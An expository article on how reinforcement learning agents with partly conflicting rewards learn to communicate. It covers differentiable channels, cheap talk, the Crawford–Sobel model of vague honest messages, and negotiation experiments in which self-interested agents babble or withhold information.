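# Communication between reinforcement learning agents whose interests partly conflict

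## Agents with partly shared goals and a channel between them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring the outcomes of its actions with a numerical reward and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, often with a channel for passing messages whose meaning emerges during training. This can work very well when all the agents earn the same reward. Often, though, their rewards only partly overlap, so an agent that knows something useful has reasons to share it and other reasons to withhold it, make it vague or lie.

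Two cars, one on a motorway and one on the ramp, will reach the same stretch of lane at about the same time. Neither gains from a crash or from both stopping to wait. Their interests conflict only over who goes first, since the car that yields loses time. If the cars have a radio link, one can send "I am slowing down, take the gap", which helps both if it is true. A true "I can't brake in time" also helps both, but a car can send the same message falsely to win the gap, and the other car receives the same signal in either case.

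### A message as one more action

At each time step, an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training aims for a high return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves that estimate toward a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times its highest current estimate for the next situation. If a neural network produces the estimates, the training program makes this adjustment by gradient descent. It computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the squared difference between the estimate and the target, then shifts each weight a little in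 the direction that reduces it.

When several agents interact, each has its own observations, actions and reward, and what happens next depends on all their actions. Usually no agent sees the whole situation, which makes communication worthwhile. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, each agent can be trained as if the others were part of its environment while they stay fixed, but not once they all learn at the same time. Simultaneous learning is a particular problem for messages, because a receiver may have just learned what a signal means when the sender's training changes how the sender uses it.

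A channel gives every agent one more output and one more input. In the notation of the survey *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agent i computes a message mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ) from its observation oᵢ and its memory hᵢ. It merges the messages it receives into a single vector cᵢ, for instance by averaging them, and then draws its action from a policy πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ). Sending a message is also an action, but it does not change the environment directly, and it can affect the sender's reward only through what the receivers do after reading it.

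Here, an agent "wants" whatever raises its training reward. It "lies" when it has learned to send a message in one situation that receivers have learned to associate with a different situation.

### Three kinds of game

Game theorists call any such interaction a game and sort games by how the players' rewards relate. In a shared-reward game, all players get the same reward, as when two robots carry a table together. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. In a mixed-motive game, also called general-sum, the rewards are neither identical nor exactly opposed, as in the merge.

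Pant and Yu (2026) present *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of test environments for games with partly shared goals. They borrow the maxim "cooperate to grow the pie, compete to split the pie" from the business strategists Brandenburger and Nalebuff, and treat the weight between the two motives as adjustable. A simple way to do this with two players is to train each agent on its own reward plus w times the other's. At w = 1, both agents maximize the same sum and so form a team. At w = −1, each maximizes its lead over the other, so they are pure opponents whatever the original payoffs were.

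A self-interested agent has w = 0 and learns from its own reward alone, while a prosocial agent learns from the sum of its own and the others' rewards. Two prosocial cars at a merge are therefore trained as a team, even though only one of them can go first. If they learn to exchange honest messages, that is very little evidence that cars with different owners would do the same.

Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who reason this way end up with 1 each. If they play only once, a promise to cooperate changes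 nothing, since the promiser still does better by defecting. The conflict is milder when two cars merge, because a car that is sure the other will not give way does best to yield. An announcement can therefore settle who goes first, provided the other car believes it.

Researchers have turned the classic dilemmas into small video-game worlds for learning agents. Pant and Yu list Gathering, an extended prisoner's dilemma; Cleanup, in which agents must contribute to a public good; Harvest, in which they can exhaust a common resource; and Wolfpack, which is based on the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt fits the strict definition less well, because hunting together is best for each player as long as the partner does so too.

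### How a team learns to talk

A design from the shared-reward case shaped much of the later work. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared two ways for a team to invent its own code. RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning) treats the message like any other action and learns it by trial and error. DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) connects the agents' networks during training.

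A small example in the paper's appendix shows why trial and error does badly. The sender sees a random bit, and the receiver sees another random bit and picks one of two actions. The team earns +1 if the two bits and the action add up to an even number and −1 if the sum is odd, so the receiver needs the sender's bit. Before the two have a code, the receiver is right half the time whatever it does, so the average reward after every message is zero and the sender has nothing to learn from. To find the code by luck, the sender would have to start using its messages consistently just as the receiver started reading them that way.

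DIAL gets around this as follows.

1. Each agent's network takes in its own observation, its memory and the messages sent at the previous step. It puts out a value for each possible action and, separately, a message. During training the message is a real number, even if the finished agents may send only a single bit.
2. The training program adds random noise to that number, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, and feeds it straight into the receiver's network.
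3. The receiver acts and the team gets its reward. The receiver's estimate of the return turns out to be off by some amount.
4. Gradient descent traces this error back through the receiver's weights to its inputs. The message is one of those inputs, so the calculation also yields how the error would have changed had the message been slightly larger or smaller.
5. The calculation carries on into the sender's network and adjusts the weights that produced the message, so that next time the message leaves the receiver with a smaller error.

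A link of this kind is a differentiable channel. In the two-bit example, it gives the sender a useful training signal from the beginning. The corrections depend on what the receiver saw and did in each round, so they do not cancel out as the rewards do. After training, the link is removed, and each agent runs by itself and rounds its message to 0 or 1. Little is lost in the rounding because the noise drives the messages into two well-separated clusters.

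Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by setting a light switch. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been in the room. With three prisoners, every method found the best strategy within 5,000 rounds of play. With four, DIAL with shared weights did best, and RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another task, each agent had to name a handwritten digit that only its partner could see, after four one-bit messages. RIAL failed to learn the task, while the DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits.

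### Why the design needs a sender who wants the receiver to succeed

In DIAL, the receiver's error flows back to the sender. This is harmless in a team because both agents earn the same reward, so a receiver that judges its options better earns more for both. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that such a continuous link turns the two agents into one large network, in which each has access to the other's internal state. They consider the agents separate only when the channel is discrete and each agent learns from reward alone.

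If the two cars at the merge were trained this way with separate rewards, the ramp car's transmitter would learn to send whatever made the other car's estimates more accurate, including "I could easily brake." For a single message with no reply, the ramp car's own reward would not enter the correction. The ramp car would be honest because its training serves the other car, so nobody who wanted their own car to get through quickly would train it this way. One alternative is to cut the link, but the sender must then learn by trial and error, with its difficulties. Another is to pass the sender's own reward back through a model of the receiver, so that the sender learns which messages move the receiver in its favour, true or not.

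For years, most research on communication between learning agents assumed that the agents were on the same team. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) classifies 32 methods. All 32 had been tested on cooperative tasks, five of them also on tasks with self-interested rewards, and one on an openly competitive task. In 22 of the 32, including three of the five tested with self-interested rewards, the sender learns from gradients passed back from the receiver. One of those three, DGN, was tested in a game where agents earned a reward for eating food and a larger one for attacking each other, and with communication they learned to share the food. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what selfish senders would communicate, because the senders' training partly served their receivers.

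### Messages that cost nothing and prove nothing

Economists call the ordinary message channel cheap talk. Lazaridou and Baroni, following the economists Farrell and Rabin, define it by three properties. Messages are costless, meaning the sender incurs no penalty for sending one. They are non-binding, so a car that has announced it will yield can still accelerate. They are also unverifiable. For example, the car on the main road cannot inspect the brakes of the car on the ramp. Most devices for making agents credible remove one of these properties by attaching a penalty to sending messages, holding senders to their promises or giving receivers something to check.

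In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) use what they regard as the simplest game of this kind. Two agents exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs, then each picks an action, and a table gives both agents' payoffs for those actions. The payoffs are general-sum, so the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict.

The messages in DIAL are also cheap talk, but this is harmless because a team member gains nothing by lying. Outside a team, senders may send whatever messages benefit them, and a receiver that does better by ignoring the messages will learn to ignore them. Senders then have no reason to make them informative. This outcome is called babbling, and it is hard to leave because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Teams can get stuck in it too. In the example of the two bits, the sender learns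 by trial and error and babbles to a receiver that ignores its messages, though both would benefit from a shared code.

### Being understood, being believed, keeping quiet and being overheard

A sender is understood if the receiver learns from the message what the sender knows, and believed if the receiver takes the message at face value. A liar wants to be believed but not understood. In a team, being believed and being understood are equivalent.

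| | Shared reward | Zero-sum, two players | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sender want to be understood? | Yes | No, since whatever helps the receiver hurts the sender | Yes where interests agree, often not where they clash |
| Does it want to be believed? | Yes, and it has no reason to lie | Yes, when it lies, so the receiver should not listen | Yes, whether or not the message is true |
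| Can silence pay? | Only to save bandwidth or avoid clutter | It never costs anything | Yes, if the receiver would use the information against the sender |
| Who may listen? | Anyone in the team | Nobody on the other side | It depends on the message and on the listener |

Zero-sum games are the simplest case. According to *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on learned languages, negotiation is of no use in these games. Agents seem to learn this. Zhu and colleagues found only one competitive test, which used a system named IC3Net. Each agent had its own reward and a gate, a learned on/off decision about whether to send at a given step. Opponents ended up not communicating, which kept others from exploiting the information they would have sent. Competing agents used the channel only when it benefited them, for instance before they had reached their target.

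When motives are mixed, silence can itself reveal information. If every car with weak brakes reports them and gets the gap, a car that stays silent more or less reveals that its brakes work. Silence hides what a sender knows only if some senders with nothing to hide also stay silent, or if the receiver cannot tell whether the sender had anything to report.

*Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021) describes a direct experiment, listed in the last row of the table, in which two predators were trained to chase two prey. Each predator had to catch a particular prey, but only its teammate knew which one, so the predators learned to tell each other through a channel modelled on DIAL. The experiment was run with prey that could not hear the messages and with prey that could, and so could work out which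 of them each predator was after. The table gives the predators' results from five training runs. The rewards are negative and depend on the predators' distance from their targets, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Predators' condition | Average reward over training | Average of the best reward in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees its own target | −50.9 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.5 | −17.6 |
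| Messages the prey can hear | −129.2 | −24.0 |
| No messages | −119.8 | −43.6 |

Vanneste and colleagues conclude that the predators perform significantly worse when the prey can eavesdrop. They do not attribute this to the code, since the predators learned a working one with and without eavesdropping. On average, predators whose messages were overheard did slightly worse than predators that sent none. But the spread around each average is about 70 to 76 points, far more than the gap between them, and at their best the overheard predators did much better than the silent ones. Eavesdropping therefore made communication less valuable, but it is not clear that it removed the benefit entirely.

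"Mixed" means something different in that title than it does at the merge. The predators share a reward and their opponents are outside the conversation, so the sender never has a reason to mislead the receiver, and a DIAL-style link between the two is safe. The defence is to keep the message private from the opponents, and Vanneste and colleagues suggest encryption as a next step. At the merge, the car that needs the information is also the sender's rival for the gap, so encryption doesn't help. How much a self-interested sender will tell it depends on how far apart the two cars' preferred outcomes are.

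## How much a self-interested sender will reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard answer. The Crawford–Sobel model has one sender, one receiver and a bias, which is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. The sender can still send true but vague messages when the bias is small, but the receiver has no reason to listen when it is large.

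### The model

The sender observes a state of the world, θ. The receiver does not see θ and chooses an action, a, that affects them both. In the simplest version, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)², which is smallest when the action equals the state. The sender's loss is (a − θ − b)², which is smallest when the action is higher than the state by the bias b. Before the receiver acts, the sender can send any message. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it appears in neither loss. Both agents know b and the distribution of θ.

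At the merge, θ could be the gap the ramp car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. This depends on the ramp car's load and brakes, and only the ramp car knows it. The car on the main road is willing to open a gap of exactly θ, since a smaller one is dangerous and a larger one wastes its time. The ramp car would like slightly more room than it needs. If b = 0.1, it wants a gap of θ + 0.1.

An equilibrium is a sending rule and an acting rule such that neither agent gains by changing only its own rule. In every state, the sender picks the message that is best for it, given how the receiver reacts. The receiver responds to each message with its best action, given the states in which the sender sends that message. With squared losses, that action is the average of the states the receiver still considers possible.

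### Why exact reports fail

If the main-road car believes the ramp car's reports, a ramp car that needs a gap of 0.5 will report 0.6, because that gets it the gap it likes best. If the main-road car works this out and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the ramp car will report 0.7. More generally, if the receiver discounts claims by some amount c, a sender with bias b adds b + c (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*). Changing the code doesn't help, because if every state has its own message, the sender can send the message for a slightly higher state. With a continuous state, full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, however small the bias.

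Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can be useful even when interests differ, because a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver only ever draws one of a few conclusions, the sender may find that even the smallest available exaggeration is too large to be worth making.

### A vague report that is true

With b still at 0.1, the ramp car has two messages. It sends "small" if the gap it needs, θ, is below some cut-off x and "large" if it is above. After "small", θ must lie between 0 and x, so the receiver chooses the average, x/2. After "large", it chooses (1 + x)/2.

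The sender prefers whichever of these two actions is closer to θ + 0.1. For the code to hold, a sender exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the messages. If it preferred "large", senders just below x would prefer "large" as well and would lie. So the action that the cut-off sender likes best, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between the receiver's two actions:

x + 0.1 = ½ · [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = (2x + 1)/4

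This gives x = 0.3. The receiver's actions are 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large".

A ramp car that needs a gap of 0.2 would prefer one of 0.3. If it truthfully sends "small", it gets 0.15, which is 0.15 less than it prefers. If it sends "large", it gets 0.65, which is 0.35 more than it prefers. It would overstate its need slightly if it could, but no message leads to a slightly bigger gap, so it sends the true one.

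The receiver's expected loss is the variance that remains after it receives the message. For a state spread evenly over an interval of length L, that variance is L²/12. The receiver gets the message "small" 30% of the time, which leaves a variance of 0.3²/12, and "large" 70% of the time, which leaves 0.7²/12. The average is about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no message, so a vague one-bit message removes more than 60% of the loss.

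The sender gains as much from the messages as the receiver does. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, shows that with squared losses the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². Here the sender's expected loss is about 0.041 with the two messages and 0.093 without them. If the sender could be made to report the state exactly, it would lose only b², or 0.01. The sender's incentive to exaggerate therefore raises its own expected loss, which is why it can gain from committing to a reporting rule before it sees the state.

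### How the bias limits the number of messages

The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more than two intervals. Wolitzky writes the boundaries as θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to 1, and derives

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Subtracting θₙ from both sides shows what this means. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. In the example, 0.7 is 0.3 plus 0.4. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which is Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must equal 1 and ℓ must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

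2N(N − 1)b < 1

Two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, a single interval covers the whole range, and the message gives the receiver no information.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of lowest interval | Length of highest interval | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
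| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |

The intervals are uneven because the sender only wants to exaggerate upward. A ramp car that needs very little room can say so almost exactly, since a car that needs more has no reason to claim so little. High claims may be exaggerated, so they have to be vague. Even at b = 0.01, the top message covers about a quarter of the range.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, for a much wider class of preferences than squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the published proof and repaired it, so the theorem stands. The number of messages is finite because any two actions that the receiver might choose in an equilibrium are at least b apart, and only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1. They are at least b apart because there is a state in which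 the sender is indifferent between them, and in that state the sender's and receiver's favourite actions, which are b apart, both lie between the two.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that when agents learn to communicate, a wider channel does not make their messages more precise in equilibrium, because the number of messages that can carry distinct meanings depends on the sender's bias, not on the bandwidth.

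A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can still be fully honest when its information takes only a few values, as it often does in experiments. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. Honesty fails at this bias because a sender in state 0 wants an action of 3/16, which it would miss by 3/16 if it told the truth but by only 1/16 if it posed as 1/4. If the bias were below 1/8, half the distance between neighbouring states, even the smallest lie would overshoot by more than the truth falls short, and every sender would report its state exactly. Agents with conflicting rewards can therefore be perfectly honest in a test environment with a few widely spaced states, but may stop being honest when the states are closer together.

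### Babbling is always an equilibrium

The first row of the table describes babbling. It is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero, because a receiver gains nothing by reading noise and a sender gains nothing by sending anything else to a receiver that ignores it. This is a problem for agents that begin with random messages, since they start out close to babbling. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run which ends with an unused channel has converged to one of the equilibria of its game. The designer then needs a way to steer the agents toward another one.

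Babbling, in which the sender's symbols carry no information, is an equilibrium, but it can be fragile. Suppose the sender accidentally uses one symbol slightly more often in one state than in another. A receiver that notices gains a little by responding to the symbol, and if interests agree, the sender then gains by using it more consistently. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) proves that a Q-learning sender escapes from babbling in this way when the agents' interests agree fully and the receiver always responds optimally to the sender's current rule. The receiver's quick response matters because two agents that both learn slowly may miss the accidental pattern.

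Farrell and Rabin explain why people rarely babble at each other. In their example, a company, Rayco, wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, and Sally wants the same. In theory, she could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, so long as Rayco understood, or Rayco could treat everything she says as noise. In practice, she says "my ability is high", and Rayco believes her because it knows what the words usually mean and sees that she has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin therefore assume that a listener may doubt a message but will understand it. Agents that invent their code during training cannot rely on this. Their messages have no usual meaning at first, so the receiver may fail to understand a message that it would have no reason to doubt.

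### Why pure opponents have nothing to tell each other

Zero-sum games are a special case of constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In any constant-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no message can help both.

It also follows that messages don't change the payoffs in equilibrium. Let V be the most the receiver can expect with no message. The receiver can always expect at least V, because it can ignore what it hears. If messages gave it more than V, the sender would get less than the total minus V. But the sender could instead send the same symbols at random, with the same frequencies but regardless of the state. The receiver's actions would then be independent of the state, so it would expect at most V, and the sender would get at least the total minus V. The sender would therefore switch, so a code that gives the receiver more than V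 cannot be an equilibrium.

This argument works only if the players' payoffs are exactly opposed. Wolitzky points out that it fails for players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders, because they can still differ in how much each outcome matters to them.

Large conflicts of interest can also block communication that would bring large gains. In the Crawford–Sobel model with b = 0.25, exact honesty would cut the sender's expected loss from about 0.146 to about 0.063 and the receiver's from 0.083 to zero, but babbling is the only equilibrium. Similarly, in Farrell and Rabin's second Sally example, the demanding job is now better paid, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would say "my ability is high" in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

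Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender with a very strong bias can still be useful. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one of them. The goods' values to the buyer are independent and anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows them. The buyer could instead spend the money on something else with a value in the same range. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good it sells, so it can credibly say which is better, although telling the buyer that the goods are excellent would achieve nothing. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, so identifying it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

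Similarly, a ramp car that exaggerates how much room it needs might still honestly say which of two similar gaps it is heading for. It is unclear how robust this kind of honesty is. Wolitzky notes that it requires the sender to be exactly indifferent, so a slight private preference for one of the goods might determine the message instead.

### Two tests for a statement

The model so far concerns facts that the sender knows. Agents also talk about what they will do, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is self-committing if carrying it out is the speaker's best choice once the speaker thinks the listener believes it.

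Their example of a statement that passes both tests concerns two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and are about to leave work in separate cars. The town has several equally good restaurants. Susan and Roberto each get a payoff of 3 if they go to the same one and 0 if they don't. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe this if it is true but not if she is going somewhere else, because he would then turn up at the wrong place. And if she thinks he believes her, she expects him at Eatery 2 and wants to go there herself. For both reasons, Roberto can safely believe her.

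A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is not credible, for two reasons. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto share a project, and defecting means slacking. Susan says, "I will put in high effort." She wants Roberto to believe this even if she plans to slack, because she gains if he works hard. His belief also gives her no reason to keep the promise, since she does better by slacking whatever he does.

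The Stag Hunt falls between the two. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to do the same. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the statement is therefore not credible and that talk achieves nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal. An experiment can settle which view holds for learning agents.

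The tests give different results for two messages a car might send at the merge. "I can't brake in time" is a claim about a fact, and it is not self-signalling because a car with good brakes would also like the other car to believe it. "I am going first" is a statement of intent, and it passes both tests. A car wants the other to believe this message only if it does plan to go first, because if it planned to yield, both cars would stop. And if the other car believes the message and gives way, the sender's best move is to go first.

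But both cars can send that message. Farrell and Rabin describe the same problem in a game where two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or to a prize fight. Each can credibly announce a destination, but if the announcements differ, they cancel each other out. A fixed convention about who decides, such as a rule about which car has priority, can then work better than talk.

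### Which equilibrium the agents will reach

With b = 0.05 the Crawford–Sobel model has three equilibria, with one, two and three intervals, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one occurs. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender sees the state both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Once the sender knows the state, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer. Suppose that b = 0.1 and the ramp car needs a gap of 0.4. It would like 0.5, which it would get if the other car ignored all messages. In the two-message equilibrium it sends "large" and gets 0.65.

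Wolitzky reports an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for the finest equilibrium, the one with the most intervals. An equilibrium fails their test if a sender in the lowest state would gain by revealing that state. If the agents babble at b = 0.1, the receiver chooses 0.5, although a sender in state 0 wants 0.1. If the sender could convince the receiver that the state is 0, the receiver would choose 0, which is much closer. In the two-message equilibrium the receiver already chooses 0.15, which is closer still, so the sender would not gain. In the model with evenly spread states and squared losses, only the finest equilibrium passes the test. The reasoning is that the receiver should believe a sender with an upward bias when it claims the lowest state. But making that claim again assumes a shared language.

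A limited vocabulary can also make a sender reveal more than it wants to. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco before it hires her, it hires her for that task and she gets 2. If Rayco doesn't know, it hires her as a manager who chooses the task, and she gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the task, but only because Rayco interprets everything she could say as naming one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin find this ludicrous for people, since Sally could say, "I won't tell you." But it may be a fair description of two trained agents with a two-symbol channel and no option to stay silent, in which case the channel's designer has partly decided what the sender can keep to itself.

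The theory doesn't explain how agents reach an equilibrium. It assumes that both sides know the bias, know how likely each state is and respond optimally to each other's rule. Learning agents learn only from their rewards, and each one's rule changes while the other is adapting to it. The bound on the number of intervals applies only to equilibria, which learners need not reach, although Garrido-Merchán calls it a hard limit that no architecture can exceed. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the Q-learning sender never settled on an equilibrium, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

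## What reinforcement learners do with a free channel

One of the first experiments with modern methods suggested that self-interested agents cannot learn to use a free channel. Three years later, a second group reran the game and traced the failure to its rules.

### Dividing a pool of items

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained two agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game starts with a random pool of up to five items of each kind. For each kind, each agent also draws a private value per item, between 0 and 10. The agents take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or making a new one. Each agent's reward is the total value of the items it gets, based on its own private values. If the turns run out before they agree, both get nothing.

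In early trials, every game had a limit of ten turns. Agent A, which moved first, could wait until its last turn to demand nearly everything, and agent B had to accept or leave with nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore drew the limit at random, between four and ten turns, so that neither agent knew which turn would be the last.

The agents can have two channels, only one of them, or neither. The first shows each agent the other's proposals. Proposals are binding, because the other agent can accept one as it stands. The second carries free messages of up to six symbols from an alphabet of eleven. The symbols have no meaning at the start and nothing ties them to the proposals, so the messages are cheap talk. An agent that cannot see proposals can still accept one, but without knowing its terms.

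Each agent learned from reward alone, with no gradients passing between them, over 500,000 batches of 128 games. The table shows their joint reward as a share of the maximum possible from any division of the pool, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Agents | No channel | Free messages only | Visible proposals and free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

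Free messages did not noticeably help the self-interested agents. The gap of 0.02 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.22 between games. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. With self-interested agents, it got 21% of A's values and 25% of B's right, compared with 20% for a guess made without messages. With prosocial agents, it got 26% of A's values and 81% of B's right. In the prosocial pair, B announced its values, and A compared them with its own and worked out the best split.

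A joint reward of 0.75 is weak evidence of compromise, because the agents would score nearly as much if one of them took everything. An item is worth 5 on average to an agent that takes the whole pool, and about 6.8 on average to whichever agent values it more, so the taker alone collects about 73% of the maximum. Self-interested agents with free messages behaved roughly this way. They kept switching, apparently at random, between one agent taking all the items and the other doing so.

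Prosocial agents score well without messages for a similar reason. If one of them keeps every item it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest to its partner, the expected total is about 93% of the maximum, even though the agent knows nothing about its partner's values. Messages could therefore add only the last few percentage points, and they added most of them.

Self-interested agents did learn to bargain when they could see each other's proposals. In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. Both opened by asking for more than they finally got. After four proposals, B got four peppers and one cherry, and A got the rest. A scored 37 and B scored 35, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

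Cao and colleagues concluded that their results support the hypothesis that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also cited Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once the agents' interests diverge by a finite amount, which is too strong because the Crawford–Sobel model still allows vague messages when the bias is moderate. They also suggested that the agents failed to communicate because they played each game only once and kept no memory of earlier games, so nobody could punish a liar later.

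### Conflict measured in degrees

In the negotiation game, the mix of shared and opposed interests changes with every draw of the private values. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a game in which a single number, b, sets the degree of conflict. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, and the receiver sees neither target. The sender sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 64 to 256, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

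If the message carries no information, the receiver can only guess. A guess is on average 90 degrees from any target, so each agent expects to lose 90 and their losses add up to 180. If the receiver knew the sender's target exactly, it could pick any point on the short arc between the two targets, and the losses would add up to b, the angle between the targets, which is the smallest total possible. With b = 60, for example, each agent loses 30 degrees at the midpoint instead of 90. At b = 0 the agents have the same target and are a team. At b = 180 moving toward one target always means moving equally far from the other, so the losses always add up to 180 and the agents are pure opponents.

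Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the sender on its own reward by trial and error. They rejected a differentiable channel because they thought it would give the sender an unfair advantage by letting it compute its best message through the receiver's network. They varied the level of conflict from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. At each level they tried 100 random combinations of training settings, ran each combination five times, and kept the one with the lowest total loss.

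The total loss rose with b. The agents passed useful information when b was 90 degrees or less, but only a negligible and erratic amount from about 120 degrees. At 180 degrees, the messages carried no information after some early instability. Even the agents at b = 0 fell short of the optimum, partly because a limited set of symbols cannot represent every point on a circle. These are the best results out of 100 attempts, so they show that ordinary training can produce communication under partial conflict, which Cao's result had put in doubt, but they are weaker evidence about a typical training run.

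Noukhovitch and colleagues present this as agreement with Crawford and Sobel. The overall pattern does agree, but Crawford and Sobel's equilibria cannot carry over from a line to a circle. On a line, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one before it. The same rule holds on a circle, because the receiver's best reply to an evenly spread arc is still the arc's midpoint, shifted by b. But the intervals cannot keep getting longer all the way around, because the last one is followed by the first. So no code made of intervals is an equilibrium at any b between 0 and 180 degrees, yet the learners communicated at 30, 60 and 90 degrees.

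This is probably because the agents never reached an equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues mention that their agents generally did not converge to one policy, although their losses held steady. The sender can keep changing its code to gain an advantage while the receiver keeps catching up, and the messages can be informative throughout.

### An agent that did better in silence

Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the negotiation game with self-interested agents. When the agents could see each other's proposals, the results were similar to the original ones. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, though it was now A instead of B. The researchers could not reproduce the original result for free messages, even after several weeks of work and help from the original researchers. In the original, the two agents' average shares had been fairly even, with wild swings during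 training. In the new runs, A took almost the whole pool with or without free messages. Drawing the number of turns at random had not removed the first mover's advantage.

One possible reason was that a code of symbol strings is too hard to learn. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave the agents a much easier channel. An agent only had to choose whether to show or blank out each of the three numbers in its proposal. It could learn to share its proposal almost at once if sharing raised its reward.

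The rewards did not change. B tended to show its proposals, but A learned to blank out everything, and one silent agent was enough to keep the game as it was. A did this because its training reward favoured silence, not because it had difficulty with the channel. It got nearly all the items when proposals were hidden and a much smaller share when they were visible.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how a game ends. In the original rules, an agent could accept a proposal without seeing it, and B learned too easily to accept whatever A had asked for. The new rules removed the separate move for accepting, so a game ends only when an agent's proposal matches its opponent's last one. Agents that cannot communicate rarely make matching proposals, so both now did badly without messages. Both earned more with free messages, but learning was still somewhat chaotic and the total reward was low.

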